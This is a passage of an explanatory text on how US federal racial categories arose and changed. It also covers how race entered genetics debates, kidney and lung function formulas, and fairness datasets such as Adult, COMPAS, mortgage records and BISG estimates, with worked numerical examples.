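Directive 15 applied to new federal forms immediately and to existing ones by 1980. Agencies used its categories in surveys, school reports, mortgage records, voting rights cases and medical research. The Adult dataset, which machine learning researchers drew from the Census Bureau's 1994 population survey, still has "Asian-Pac-Islander" as a value for race.

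The directive allowed two formats. Statistical agencies mostly asked about race and Hispanic origin separately. The EEOC and the education and health civil rights offices preferred a single list of five categories, in which White and Black excluded people of Hispanic origin, because an observer could easily use it to classify people. The University of Nebraska at Kearney's *Identification of Race-Ethnicity* reproduces the EEOC's version, in which no one may be counted in more than one category.

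The two formats gave different numbers for the same people. A Black Puerto Rican was Black and Hispanic in a two-question survey but only Hispanic on an EEO-1 report. An investigator who compared an employer's Black share with the census share of all Black people, without first removing Black Hispanics from the census figure, would overstate the shortfall of Black employees. Directive 15 made this correction possible by requiring agencies that used two questions to report how many White and Black people were Hispanic. Investigators could not instead add Black Hispanics to the EEO-1 count, because the combined list did not record the race of anyone marked Hispanic.

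### The 1997 revision

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first tried to change the list of racial categories in 1988, when it proposed adding an "Other" race and requiring self-identification. Many multiracial groups supported this. According to OMB's *Recommendations From the Interagency Committee* (1997), the EEOC, the Justice Department's civil rights division and large companies objected that the existing data were adequate and that a change would be expensive and break the historical series. Some members of minorities suspected an attempt to reduce their official numbers. OMB dropped the proposal.

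Criticism of the categories grew after the 1990 census as immigration and intermarriage increased, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began a four-year review in 1993. The main dispute was over how to classify people with parents of different races. Some campaigners wanted a "multiracial" box, which would have counted these people but hidden their particular races. OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) let people mark one or more races instead. Most commenters supported this, but tribal governments opposed it, and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund wanted to know how agencies would tabulate the answers.

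| | 1977 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Four | Five |
| Asian and Pacific people | One category | "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander" |
| American Indian | Peoples of North America | Peoples of North, Central and South America |
| Mixed ancestry | One category, by community recognition | One or more races |
| Who decides | Not specified | Self-identification preferred |
| Middle Eastern people | White | White |

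OMB split the Asian and Pacific Islander category against the advice of its interagency committee. About 7,000 people had sent preprinted postcards asking OMB to move Native Hawaiians into the American Indian category, a change that tribal governments opposed. Native Hawaiians made up only about 3% of the Asian and Pacific Islander group, so its averages barely reflected their circumstances. They would form about 60% of the new Pacific category, making discrimination against them much easier to detect.

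Requests for an Arab or Middle Eastern category failed. The official reason was disagreement over its definition, and the standard continued to classify these groups as White until it was revised in 2024. Observers could still record race where self-identification was impractical, as on death certificates. The 2000 census used the new standard, but employers did not adopt it until the 2007 EEO-1 reports, and schools adopted it in 2010–11.

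### Bridging old and new counts

If people can choose any combination of five races, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible answers. To compare these with older data, or with records from agencies that had not yet switched, someone must assign each multiracial person to one of the four old races. Statisticians call this bridging, and the assigned race is an inference.

Suppose an employer hires 450 of the 900 applicants who mark only White, 12 of the 40 who mark only American Indian, and 30 of the 60 who mark both. The White selection rate is 50% under every rule below.

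| Treatment of people who marked both | American Indian applicants | Hired | Selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them in the larger group, White | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Count half of each person in each group | 70 | 27 | 39% | 0.77 |
| Count them in the smaller group, American Indian | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.84 |

Only the last rule gives a ratio that meets the four-fifths threshold. In March 2000 OMB told civil rights agencies to use much the same rule, assigning anyone who marked White and one minority race to the minority race. This rule has the same form as hypodescent, but it was meant to protect people whom others might treat as minorities, and their original answers stayed in the data. In the example, the rule hides the low selection rate of people who marked only American Indian, so an investigator should also compute the ratio without the people who marked both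 American Indian and White.

The same pattern appeared when *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* tested four bridging methods on the records of almost 1.8 million veterans. None changed the White or Black count by more than 2%, but assigning each multiracial person to the smallest group they had marked raised the number of American Indians and Alaska Natives from 7,173 to 11,093, or almost 55%.

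The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) needed a better method because its birth and death records still mostly used the old race categories, while the 2000 census used the new ones. Its National Health Interview Survey had asked people who reported several races which one best described them. *Documentation for Bridged-Race April 1, 2000 Population Estimates* (NCHS, 2003) explains that statisticians used the answers to model the probability of each choice, given a person's characteristics and county. The Census Bureau then applied the probabilities to its counts. If the model gave people of a certain age and county who reported both American Indian and White a 20% chance of choosing American Indian, 1,000 of them were counted as 200 American Indians and 800 White people.

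This is more defensible than a fixed rule because it rests on what people said about themselves, but the model's errors are largest for small groups. They matter most for American Indians and Alaska Natives, who report several races more often than other groups do, as *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies* points out. The last states adopted the multiple-race death certificate in 2017. The Center stopped bridging after 2020, so *Ten Americas*, a study of life expectancy, had to bridge the 2021 deaths itself to keep its series comparable.

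## Race in genetics and in medical formulas, 1950 to 2026

By the time Directive 15 appeared in 1977, scientists had been arguing for decades about whether racial categories correspond to human biology. Doctors kept using the categories in calculations, and until the early 2020s, standard formulas for kidney and lung function gave Black patients different results from other patients with the same measurements.

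### The UNESCO statements

In December 1949 UNESCO brought eight scholars, most of them sociologists, to Paris to define race. Their statement, published in July 1950, called race "not so much a biological phenomenon as a social myth" and proposed the term "ethnic groups" instead. The scholars still accepted that most anthropologists sorted humanity into three large divisions, Mongoloid, Negroid and Caucasoid.

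Physical anthropologists and geneticists complained that the sociologists had confused biological race with the social use of the idea, and that UNESCO's 1950 statement on race went too far in denying mental differences between groups. According to Duedahl's *From Racial Strangers to Ethnic Minorities*, the underlying dispute was over whether the natural or the social sciences should have the final word on human classification. In June 1951 UNESCO convened a second panel of physical anthropologists and geneticists, drawn where possible from the critics.

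The second panel kept race as a "classificatory device" for groups with well-developed, mainly inherited physical differences. It added that many populations fit no such classification and that even the largest groups have no sharp boundaries between them. It was more cautious than the first panel about intelligence. It found no basis for believing that groups differ in innate capacity, but conceded that some capacities might be more common in one group than another. Both panels held that equality before the law does not depend on people being equally endowed.

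UNESCO sent the 1951 text to other specialists and printed their replies in *The Race Concept* (1952). Twenty-three approved without reservation. Twenty-nine agreed in general but had criticisms, among them Geoffrey Morant and Miriam Tildesley, who had both worked on Pearson's coefficient of racial likeness. Four opposed it outright, including Ronald Fisher, who believed in innate mental differences and concluded from them that the real international problem was learning to share the planet amicably with people "of materially different nature".

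Some critics made better arguments than Fisher. The geneticist Kenneth Mather condemned Nazi race theory but pointed out that a lack of evidence for average mental differences between races did not show that there were none, and that equal treatment was justified even if such differences existed. Lionel Penrose wanted scientists to drop the word "race" and study populations, which they could define precisely. At the other extreme, Fritz Lenz, a leading race hygienist in Nazi Germany, denied that all humans belong to one species. *Antiracism and the uses of science in the post-World War II* concludes that, contrary to UNESCO's hopes, scientists still did not agree about race after the Nazi genocide.

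### Lewontin's 85%

The panels had little genetic data. By 1972 there was enough on blood groups and proteins for the geneticist Richard Lewontin to measure how much of human variation lies between races. Lewontin (1972), in *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, used 17 genes and sorted populations into seven races, mostly the conventional ones. For each gene he computed

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the frequency of each version of the gene. H is 0 if everyone has the same version, and 1 if there are two versions and they are equally common. He calculated it for each population, for each race as a whole and for the species.

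The Duffy blood group differed more between races than any other gene he studied. One version had a frequency of 7% in his African populations, 41% in his Caucasian ones and 83% in his Native American ones. H was 0.938 for the species, and averaged 0.695 within races and 0.597 within populations. So 64% of the variation (0.597 / 0.938) was within populations, 10% was between populations of the same race, and 26% was between races.

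Lewontin (1972) found that, on average across 17 genes, 85.4% of human genetic diversity was within populations, 8.3% was between populations of the same race and 6.3% was between races. Winther (2021), in *Lewontin 1972 The Apportionment of Human Diversity Apportionment Check and Recalculation*, found arithmetic mistakes for every gene, but the corrected figures of 86%, 7% and 7% are hardly different. Lewontin also gave small, isolated populations the same weight as large ones, which he said exaggerated the differences between groups.

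The figures support the claim that knowing a person's race helps little in predicting which version of a typical gene they carry. Lewontin went further, concluding that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance" and should stop.

### Edwards's reply

Anthony Edwards, a Cambridge statistician and former student of Fisher's, accepted Lewontin's calculation but not his conclusion. In *Human genetic diversity*, Edwards (2003) argued that Lewontin had looked at genes one at a time, when the information that separates populations lies in how genes vary together. Statisticians had understood this since the arguments over Pearson's coefficient, and it is why Mahalanobis's distance combines traits.

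Edwards imagined a gene with a "plus" version that 30% of one population and 70% of a second carry. For that gene, 84% of the variation is within populations, close to Lewontin's figure. Guessing someone's population from this gene alone is wrong 30% of the time. He then imagined more genes with the same frequencies, and assigned anyone with the plus version of more than half of them to the second population.

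| Genes counted | Variation within populations | People assigned to the wrong population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 20 | 84% | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

The second column never changes because it is an average over single genes. Lewontin's percentage therefore cannot show that classification is impossible. Real genes seldom differ as much as those in the example, so real classifiers need more genes.

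Edwards's argument applies to any populations whose gene frequencies differ, even slightly, so it does not show that the conventional races are the right groups to look for. With enough markers, geneticists can often place Europeans within about 500 miles of their birthplace, but they do not conclude that each region of Europe is a race. Edwards called it a dangerous mistake to base moral equality on biological similarity. Both UNESCO panels had taken a similar position.

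### How many clusters?

Researchers can also group people by their genetic data without using information about where those people come from. In 2002 Noah Rosenberg and colleagues did this with 377 genetic markers from 1,056 people in 52 populations. The program they used, STRUCTURE, estimates what fraction of each person's ancestry belongs to each of K clusters, where the user chooses K in advance.

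With K set to 2, the clusters centred on Africa and the Americas. With K set to 5, they largely matched Africa, Europe with western and southern Asia, East Asia, Oceania and the Americas. With K set to 6, the additional cluster consisted mostly of the Kalash, a small, isolated people in northwest Pakistan. The five-cluster result made the news because the clusters looked like races, but the program also produced two or six clusters when K was set to those numbers.

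Critics suggested that the clusters came from sampling people in widely separated places and none in between. *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design* (Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 993 markers and 367,220 runs of the clustering program. The runs varied the number of markers, the number of people, the number of clusters (K), the geographical spread of the sample, and whether the program assumed that gene frequencies are correlated across populations. Clusters were clearer with more markers and more people, and usually with the correlation assumption. Geographical spread had little effect. The five clusters still appeared, but with the larger set of markers the sixth cluster sometimes divided Native Americans instead of separating out the Kalash.

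Rosenberg and colleagues then fitted the genetic distance between pairs of populations to

genetic distance = 0.0032 + 0.0049 × D + 0.0153 × B

where D is the distance between them in thousands of kilometres, and B is 1 if an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara lies between them and 0 otherwise. Two populations 4,000 km apart on the same side of a barrier would have a genetic distance of about 0.023, and across one, 0.038. A barrier counts for as much as about 3,100 km of travel. Most genetic change is therefore gradual, with small jumps at the barriers, and the program finds the jumps. Adding the barrier term raised the share of variation that the equation explained only from 69% to 73%. Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that their evidence should not be read as support for any concept of "biological race".

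The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer has nevertheless argued that US racial terms refer to something biologically real. *The risk of biological race*, which criticizes this view, explains that Spencer limits it to how Americans ordinarily use the terms, with the census list as his main example. The census list resembles the five genetic clusters, but the two classify more than a billion people differently. Federal forms count both Indians and Japanese people as Asian, while the five-cluster analysis groups Indians with Europeans. Bhagat Singh Thind's lawyers had likewise argued that he, an Indian, was white.

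### Labels for geneticists, and a presidential order

Many geneticists who use federal categories know about these problems. *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized* cites interviews with 30 geneticists who used them in their research. They considered the categories arbitrary and saw them as a stopgap, but none had a clear plan for replacing them.

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that researchers stop using race as a proxy for human genetic variation and stop assigning people to ancestry groups by race. For many purposes, it preferred measures of genetic similarity, such as how closely a person's genome resembles those in a named reference sample. It accepted that race can be useful in studies of health inequality, where researchers often examine how racism affects people. It also asked researchers to explain their labels and apply them consistently.

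On 27 March 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History*, an order that criticized a Smithsonian exhibition on sculpture for promoting the view that race is "not a biological reality but a social construct". The order offered no evidence about genetics. It instructed the vice president to seek the removal of "improper ideology" from the Smithsonian's museums.

Geneticists objected quickly. Rutherford (2025), in *Biological reality*, defended the exhibition's wording as correct and pointed out that Africans are more genetically diverse than the rest of humanity combined, though Americans call nearly all of them Black. He overstated this by claiming that an Ethiopian and a Namibian differ more from each other than either does from a European, since the Namibian is probably no closer genetically to a European than to an Ethiopian. *How Trump's Executive Order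 Threatens Scientific Understanding of Health Inequities* (2025), by the biologist Joseph Graves, made a similar case. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Human differences* (2025) noted that the American Society of Human Genetics also calls race a social construct.

In *Now it's Trump vs. the Smithsonian about human races* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025), the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne disagreed with both sides. He accepted that the old idea of a few distinct races is largely wrong, but argued that racial labels have some biological meaning. He cited a study of more than 3,600 people in which genetic clusters matched self-identified race 99.84% of the time. The match is real, but participants had only four labels, and the Hispanic participants all came from a single county in Texas. A sample from across the Americas would have been much harder to sort. *Impediments to countering racist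 pseudoscience* holds that no shared set of genes or simple marker distinguishes racialized groups. This is compatible with the result Coyne cited, because the clusters depend on small differences in frequency across many genes.

### One blood test, two stages of kidney disease

Muscles release a waste product, creatinine, which the kidneys remove. A high level in the blood suggests that the kidneys are filtering slowly. Measuring the filtration rate directly takes hours, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, age and sex. From 1999 to 2021 the standard American equations also used race.

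The first formula came from a study of diet and kidney disease with 1,628 participants, of whom 197 were Black. At the same measured filtration rate, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average, so the researchers multiplied the estimate for Black patients by about 1.2 (1.212 in the version laboratories later used). They suggested that the difference arose because Black people have more muscle, but the evidence for this was weak. The multiplier was based on race as assigned by study staff, who used no explicit criteria.

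A 2009 equation, based on a larger sample, lowered the multiplier to 1.159. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dL, it was

rate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The 2021 equation has no race term:

rate = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Take a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4. The results are in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

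| Equation | Recorded as Black | Recorded as another race |
|---|---|---|
| First equation, as revised in 2006 | 63 (stage 2) | 52 (stage 3a) |
| 2009 | 63 (stage 2) | 54 (stage 3a) |
| 2021 | 58 (stage 3a) | 58 (stage 3a) |

Stage 3a covers filtration rates from 45 to 59 and counts as chronic kidney disease if it lasts three months. Stage 2 counts only if there is other evidence of damage, such as protein in the urine. Under the older equations, the same blood test result could therefore lead to a diagnosis for one man but not for another, depending on whether he was recorded as Black. A man with one Black and one white parent got whichever result matched the race marked on his form, since the equation had no value in between. Many laboratories reported both results and let the doctor choose.

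The multiplier also delayed transplants. In the United States, a patient not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney once the rate falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient needed a creatinine level about 13% higher than another patient of the same age and sex to qualify.

In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new equation. James Diao and colleagues projected in 2023 that switching to it would give about 430,000 more Black adults a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and remove the diagnosis from about 5.5 million non-Black adults. The effect on care is less clear. Researchers at Stanford found no increase in referrals to kidney specialists in their own health system after the change.

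From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to find Black kidney transplant candidates whose waiting time had started late because of the old race-adjusted equations for kidney function, and to credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 had received credit, averaging two years each.

### Lung function since Cartwright

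Doctors test lungs with a spirometer, which measures how much air a person can blow out, and compare the result with what they expect for someone of the same age, height and sex. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician who treated enslaved people on plantations, reported that their lungs held about 20% less air than white people's. He used this to argue that forced labour was good for them because it made them breathe more deeply. After the Civil War, a large study of Union soldiers also found lower capacity among Black men, without allowing for how they had lived. The historian Lundy Braun traces the racial adjustment in modern spirometry to Cartwright in *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014).

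A 1978 federal standard for textile workers exposed to cotton dust required employers to multiply expected lung function values by 0.85 for Black workers. International equations published in 2012 gave separate expected values for white people, African Americans and two groups of Asians. The values for African Americans were also about 15% below those for white people.

Suppose the 2012 equations predict that a white man of a certain age and height can blow out 4.0 litres in one second. They would predict about 3.4 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If each man manages 2.8 litres, the white man is at 70% of his predicted value and the Black man at 82%. By the traditional cut-off of 80%, only the white man has impaired lungs, a difference that could decide a disability claim.

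The race-neutral equations of 2022 use the same data but weight the groups equally. They give both men the same expected value, about 3.7 litres, which puts both at 76%, below the cut-off. The American Thoracic Society endorsed the equations in 2023. Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, after the switch, the number of people classed as having one type of impairment would rise by 141% among Black Americans and fall by 69% among white Americans. Disability payments to Black veterans could rise by more than $1 billion a year.

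### When removing race makes an estimate worse

A formula that ignores a useful predictor will usually be less accurate. The economists Charles Manski, John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani argued in 2023 that dropping race from a prediction can only leave doctors with less information about each patient. The kidney data give this some support. The developers of the 2021 equation tested it on 4,050 people whose filtration rates had been measured directly, and compared it with the 2009 equation, with and without its multiplier.

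| Equation | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.5 |

Removing race more than doubled the gap between the errors for Black patients and for other patients. A formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex must give the same estimate to two people who match on all three, so if the groups' real filtration rates differ, it can only divide the error between them. The 2021 equation splits it almost evenly. For Black patients the typical error stayed about the same size, but the equation now tends to overstate disease instead of missing it. That is a reasonable trade for someone waiting for a transplant, but a worse one for someone whose chemotherapy dose depends on the filtration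 rate, because an estimate that is too low can mean too little of the drug. For other patients the error grew, and European kidney and laboratory bodies recommended against adopting the equation partly for this reason.

Justine Bukabau and colleagues reported in 2019 that the equations worked better without the multiplier in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ivory Coast. Whatever raises creatinine in Black Americans is therefore not shared by all people of African descent. In a 2021 study of about 1,250 American kidney patients, Chi-yuan Hsu and colleagues found that the difference remained after they allowed for body composition, so muscle alone does not explain it. They also found that genetic ancestry could replace race in the equation with similar accuracy. When they used cystatin C, another substance in the blood that depends less on muscle, they needed neither race nor ancestry.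 The 2021 task force also recommended wider use of cystatin C, which costs more to test.

Removing race from lung function equations seems to have fewer drawbacks. Rajesh Kumar and colleagues found in 2010 that people with more African ancestry had lower lung capacity on average, which could reflect body proportions, genes or the conditions in which they grew up. But the purpose of the test is to find people who are ill or likely to become so. Diao and colleagues found that the old and new equations predicted symptoms, hospital care and death about equally well. If a lower capacity carries the same risk whatever a person's race, lowering the expected value for Black patients hides illness. The change still has drawbacks for some of the people the new equations reclassify, who may lose access to jobs such as firefighting or look too frail for lung surgery.

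A race term sometimes corrects for worse records. In a 2024 study of almost 78,000 adults, Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson reported that family history helped predict colorectal cancer in white participants but was much less informative for Black participants, probably because their family histories were less complete. An algorithm without race underestimated the risk for Black participants, and adding race improved its predictions. Better family histories would reduce the need for the race term, as measuring cystatin C does in estimates of kidney function.

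## Race columns in fairness datasets and estimates of missing race, 1994 to 2026

Researchers who test software for racial fairness mostly reuse a few public datasets, and the race column in each depends on who filled in the original form. Survey interviewers, a county sheriff's office and mortgage lenders produced three of the best-known columns. Datasets on car loans and credit cards usually have no race column, so analysts estimate each person's race from their surname and address.

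### The Adult dataset

In the 1990s two data-mining researchers, Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, made a practice dataset called Adult. It has 48,842 rows, one per person, and the task is to predict from facts such as age, education and occupation whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it. Toon Calders and colleagues wrote the earliest of these in 2009 and chose Adult partly because it had columns for race and sex. Fairness software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 later included it as an example.

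The documentation for the Adult dataset gave its source as the "1994 Census database", though the United States did not hold a census that year. Ding and colleagues compared Adult with more than 400 variables from the Current Population Survey, the Census Bureau's monthly survey of employment. They found exact matches for 13 of Adult's 15 columns in the survey's 1994 annual supplement.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes Adult, lists five values for race: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. These shorten the options on the survey interviewers' screens. According to the May 1994 questionnaire in the Census Bureau's *Basic Monthly Survey*, an interviewer read out a list or showed a card, asked for the race of each household member and entered one code. One member could answer for everybody, so some of the races in Adult were reported by a relative.

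Interviewers also asked about origin or descent, with options that included Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban. Kohavi and Becker kept the race answers but left out the origin answers. Someone who reported being White and Mexican appears only as White in Adult, so nobody can use the file to test how a system treats Hispanic people.

According to IPUMS's *UH_RACE_B2*, the Census Bureau began moving every "Other" answer in the survey into one of the remaining four races in January 1996, because a surge in such answers had made its estimates of the American Indian and the Asian and Pacific Islander populations far too low. If the survey had taken place two years later, the 406 people in Adult's "Other" group would all have been recorded under one of those four races.

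Users of Adult also often merge groups. By default, AI Fairness 360 compares White people with everyone else. In the data, 25% of White people earned more than $50,000, as did 27% of Asians and Pacific Islanders and about 12% of each remaining group. If a system selected exactly the people who earned that much, its selection rate for Black people would be 0.48 times the White rate. For all nonwhite people together, the ratio would be 0.60, because the merged group includes Asians and Pacific Islanders.

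Ding and colleagues were most concerned about the $50,000 cut-off. In 1994, 76% of people earned less than that, including 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A standard model was right about 85% of people overall and 91.4% of Black people, but predicting a low income for every Black person would have been right 88% of the time. Ding and colleagues recovered the actual incomes and tried cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000. Near $25,000, close to the median income, equalizing selection rates between groups reduced accuracy much more than it did near $50,000. Many published claims about how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer therefore depend partly on the $50,000 cut-off that Kohavi and Becker chose.

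### The 2021 replacement

Ding and colleagues built new datasets from the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey that the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The new income task includes 1.66 million people for 2018 alone. In other tasks, a model predicts, for example, whether people have public health insurance or a job. The race column has nine codes.

| Adult (1994 survey) | Replacement (2018 survey) |
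|---|---|
| White | White alone |
| Black | Black or African American alone |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | American Indian alone; Alaska Native alone; a third code for people who named tribes of both kinds or no tribe |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | Asian alone; Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander alone |
| Other | Some Other Race alone |
| No code | Two or More Races |
| Hispanic origin left out | Hispanic origin left out of the standard tasks |

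In the 2018 data, a standard model predicted a high income 17.7 percentage points more often for White people than for Black people. Separate cut-offs for the two groups reduced the gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. The loss of accuracy was under one point in some states and close to five in others. A model that selected both groups at equal rates in one state often did not in another, but a model fitted to 2014 data was about as fair in 2018 as in 2014.

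A model fitted to the 1994 survey correctly identified 58.0% of White people who earned over $50,000 and 46.5% of Black people who did. A model fitted to the 2018 survey, which covered over 30 times as many people, identified 66.5% and 51.7%, so the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points despite the extra data. The two years are not strictly comparable, since the surveys differ and inflation had made $50,000 a more ordinary income. Ding and colleagues point out that nobody can predict income perfectly from the facts in these surveys, so some errors remain however large the dataset is, and someone has to decide who bears them.

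The replacement improved the cut-off, size and age of the data much more than the measurement of race. Household members still answer for each other, and the main racial comparison is still between White and Black people. The Census Bureau publishes Hispanic origin for the same respondents, so researchers can add it back.

### COMPAS and the Broward County Sheriff's Office

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a 2016 test of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Reporters got the scores of Broward County defendants through a public records request and looked for new arrests in the two years after scoring. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

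| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the unequal errors in the third and fourth rows. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for both groups, as the last row shows.

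Both sides relied on the sheriff's office's unexplained race entries. The office used a single list of labels, like the one on the EEO-1 report: Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. A Black or White Hispanic person therefore got only one label. Staff recorded about 9% of the defendants as Hispanic, while the 2010 census found that a quarter of the county's residents were. Hispanic residents may have had fewer arrests, but the office probably also entered many Hispanic people as White.

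Mislabelling is unlikely to have produced ProPublica's main result, the gap in error rates between Black and White defendants. If staff had mixed up the two groups at random, the true gap would be larger than the published one, because random mistakes make the groups' rates more alike. To create the gap, staff would have needed to write "Black" mainly for White people with high scores. COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again. About 270 of those 805 would have to be mislabelled White people for the two groups' true rates to be equal, which is hard to believe. The race column is much less reliable for Hispanic defendants, and the data include too few Asian and Native American defendants for any firm conclusion.

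Researchers still use the Broward County file. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, applied causal methods to it and concluded that common models worsen the racial bias already in the data. They criticize the outcome column because it records arrests, and nobody has reliable figures on who commits crimes. The race column deserves similar scrutiny. It contains the race that county staff wrote down, so a claim that race causes higher scores in this file is about that recorded race.

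### Mortgage applications

US mortgage lenders must report the race of their applicants to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives the rules in *Appendix B to Part 1003*. Lenders must ask for race and ethnicity but cannot require an answer. If an applicant declines in person, the lender's staff must record both "on the basis of visual observation or surname". An application by video call counts as in person. If the applicant declines by post, by phone or on a website without video, the lender reports that the applicant did not provide the information.

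The same column therefore contains self-identified race, ascribed race and blanks. If an applicant declines to state their race, the entry depends on how they applied. Staff who guess must choose from five broad races and two ethnicities, while applicants may also choose a subcategory such as Korean or Samoan, so a count of Korean applicants misses every Korean who declined to answer.

Before 2018, the file did not show which race entries were guesses. Since then, lenders have also had to report whether they recorded race by observation or surname, so analysts can rerun a comparison without the guessed entries and see whether the result changes.

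### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Most other US lenders generally may not record their customers' race, though they may not discriminate by race either. To test them, analysts usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that the statistician Marc Elliott of the RAND Corporation and colleagues published in 2009. The formula is

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

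The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst computes the product for each race and divides each product by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Both terms come from the census. The Census Bureau publishes the racial breakdown of each surname that at least 100 people share, which gives P(race | surname). P(place | race) is the number of people of a race in the applicant's neighbourhood divided by the number in the whole country. These tables treat Hispanic as a separate group, so "White" means White and not Hispanic.

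In this example, an applicant called Jackson lives in an invented, mostly White neighbourhood of 4,000 people. The surname shares below are roughly the real ones.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People named Jackson | 40% | 53% | 3% | 4% |
| Residents of the neighbourhood | 3,400 | 200 | 250 | 150 |
| National population | 197 million | 38 million | 50 million | 24 million |
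| Residents per million of the group | 17.26 | 5.26 | 5.00 | 6.25 |
| Share of Jacksons × residents per million | 6.90 | 2.79 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Probability | 68.4% | 27.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

Jackson's name alone suggests that he is Black, but his address alone suggests that he is White. When the two are combined, he is more than twice as likely to be White as Black. If he lived in a neighbourhood with 3,200 Black and 400 White residents, the probability that he is Black would be over 97%.

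Because BISG estimates race from surname and neighbourhood, it works best for people who live among others of their own group. It will often miss a Black person named Jackson in a mostly White neighbourhood, and Black people in such neighbourhoods probably have higher average incomes than other Black people. Many Hispanic and Asian surnames are distinctive, but few surnames belong mostly to Black people, and hardly any identify American Indians or people of several races. Errors also arise when a wife takes the surname of a husband from another group. The census tables count people of Middle Eastern origin as White, so analysts cannot use BISG to detect discrimination against them.

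The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applicants whose race the lenders had reported. In *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014), it concluded that surname and address together were more accurate than either alone. According to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026), adding up the probabilities in this test overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%.

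The American Financial Services Association, a trade group for lenders, commissioned a study that also used mortgage data and was much more critical. Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* reports that the study found significant bias and high error rates. Its best-known finding was that, with a cut-off of 80%, the method correctly identified Black applicants less than a quarter of the time. If the estimates are sound, at least four in five people labelled Black at that cut-off should be Black, so the finding presumably means that the method missed most Black applicants, not that most people it labelled Black were of another race.

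Both tests treated the race recorded in mortgage files as correct, although lenders had inferred some of it from surnames. BISG also uses surnames, so it will tend to agree with those entries whether or not they are right. Home buyers also differ from car buyers in income and neighbourhood, so neither test shows exactly how well BISG works for car loans.

### Why labels exaggerate gaps

An analyst who has race probabilities can label anyone whose probability for one group is above a cut-off, such as 80%, and drop everyone else. The analyst can also count each person fractionally, so that Jackson counts as 0.684 of a White applicant and 0.276 of a Black one.

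Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explained why estimated race labels can inflate a racial gap. For example, a lender might approve everyone in a rich neighbourhood with 70 majority and 30 minority applicants, and nobody in a poor one with 30 majority and 70 minority applicants. It would approve 70% of the majority group and 30% of the minority group, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who labelled people by neighbourhood with a cut-off of 50% would count the 30 approved minority applicants as majority and the 30 rejected majority applicants as minority, and so report a gap of 100 points.

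Counting people fractionally gives the right answer here because approval depends only on the neighbourhood. It gives the wrong answer when the lender treats neighbours of different races differently.

| Approval rates (majority / minority) | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich 100% / 100%, poor 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich 70% / 80%, poor 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
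| Rich 80% / 70%, poor 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The top two policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the bottom one swaps the approval rates of the second so that the lender discriminates against the minority. Labels exaggerate the gap in all three cases. Fractions understate it in the last one, which is the case an investigator most wants to catch. Chen and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated approval rate of group a is

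error = −E[Cov(A = a, D | Z)] / P(A = a)

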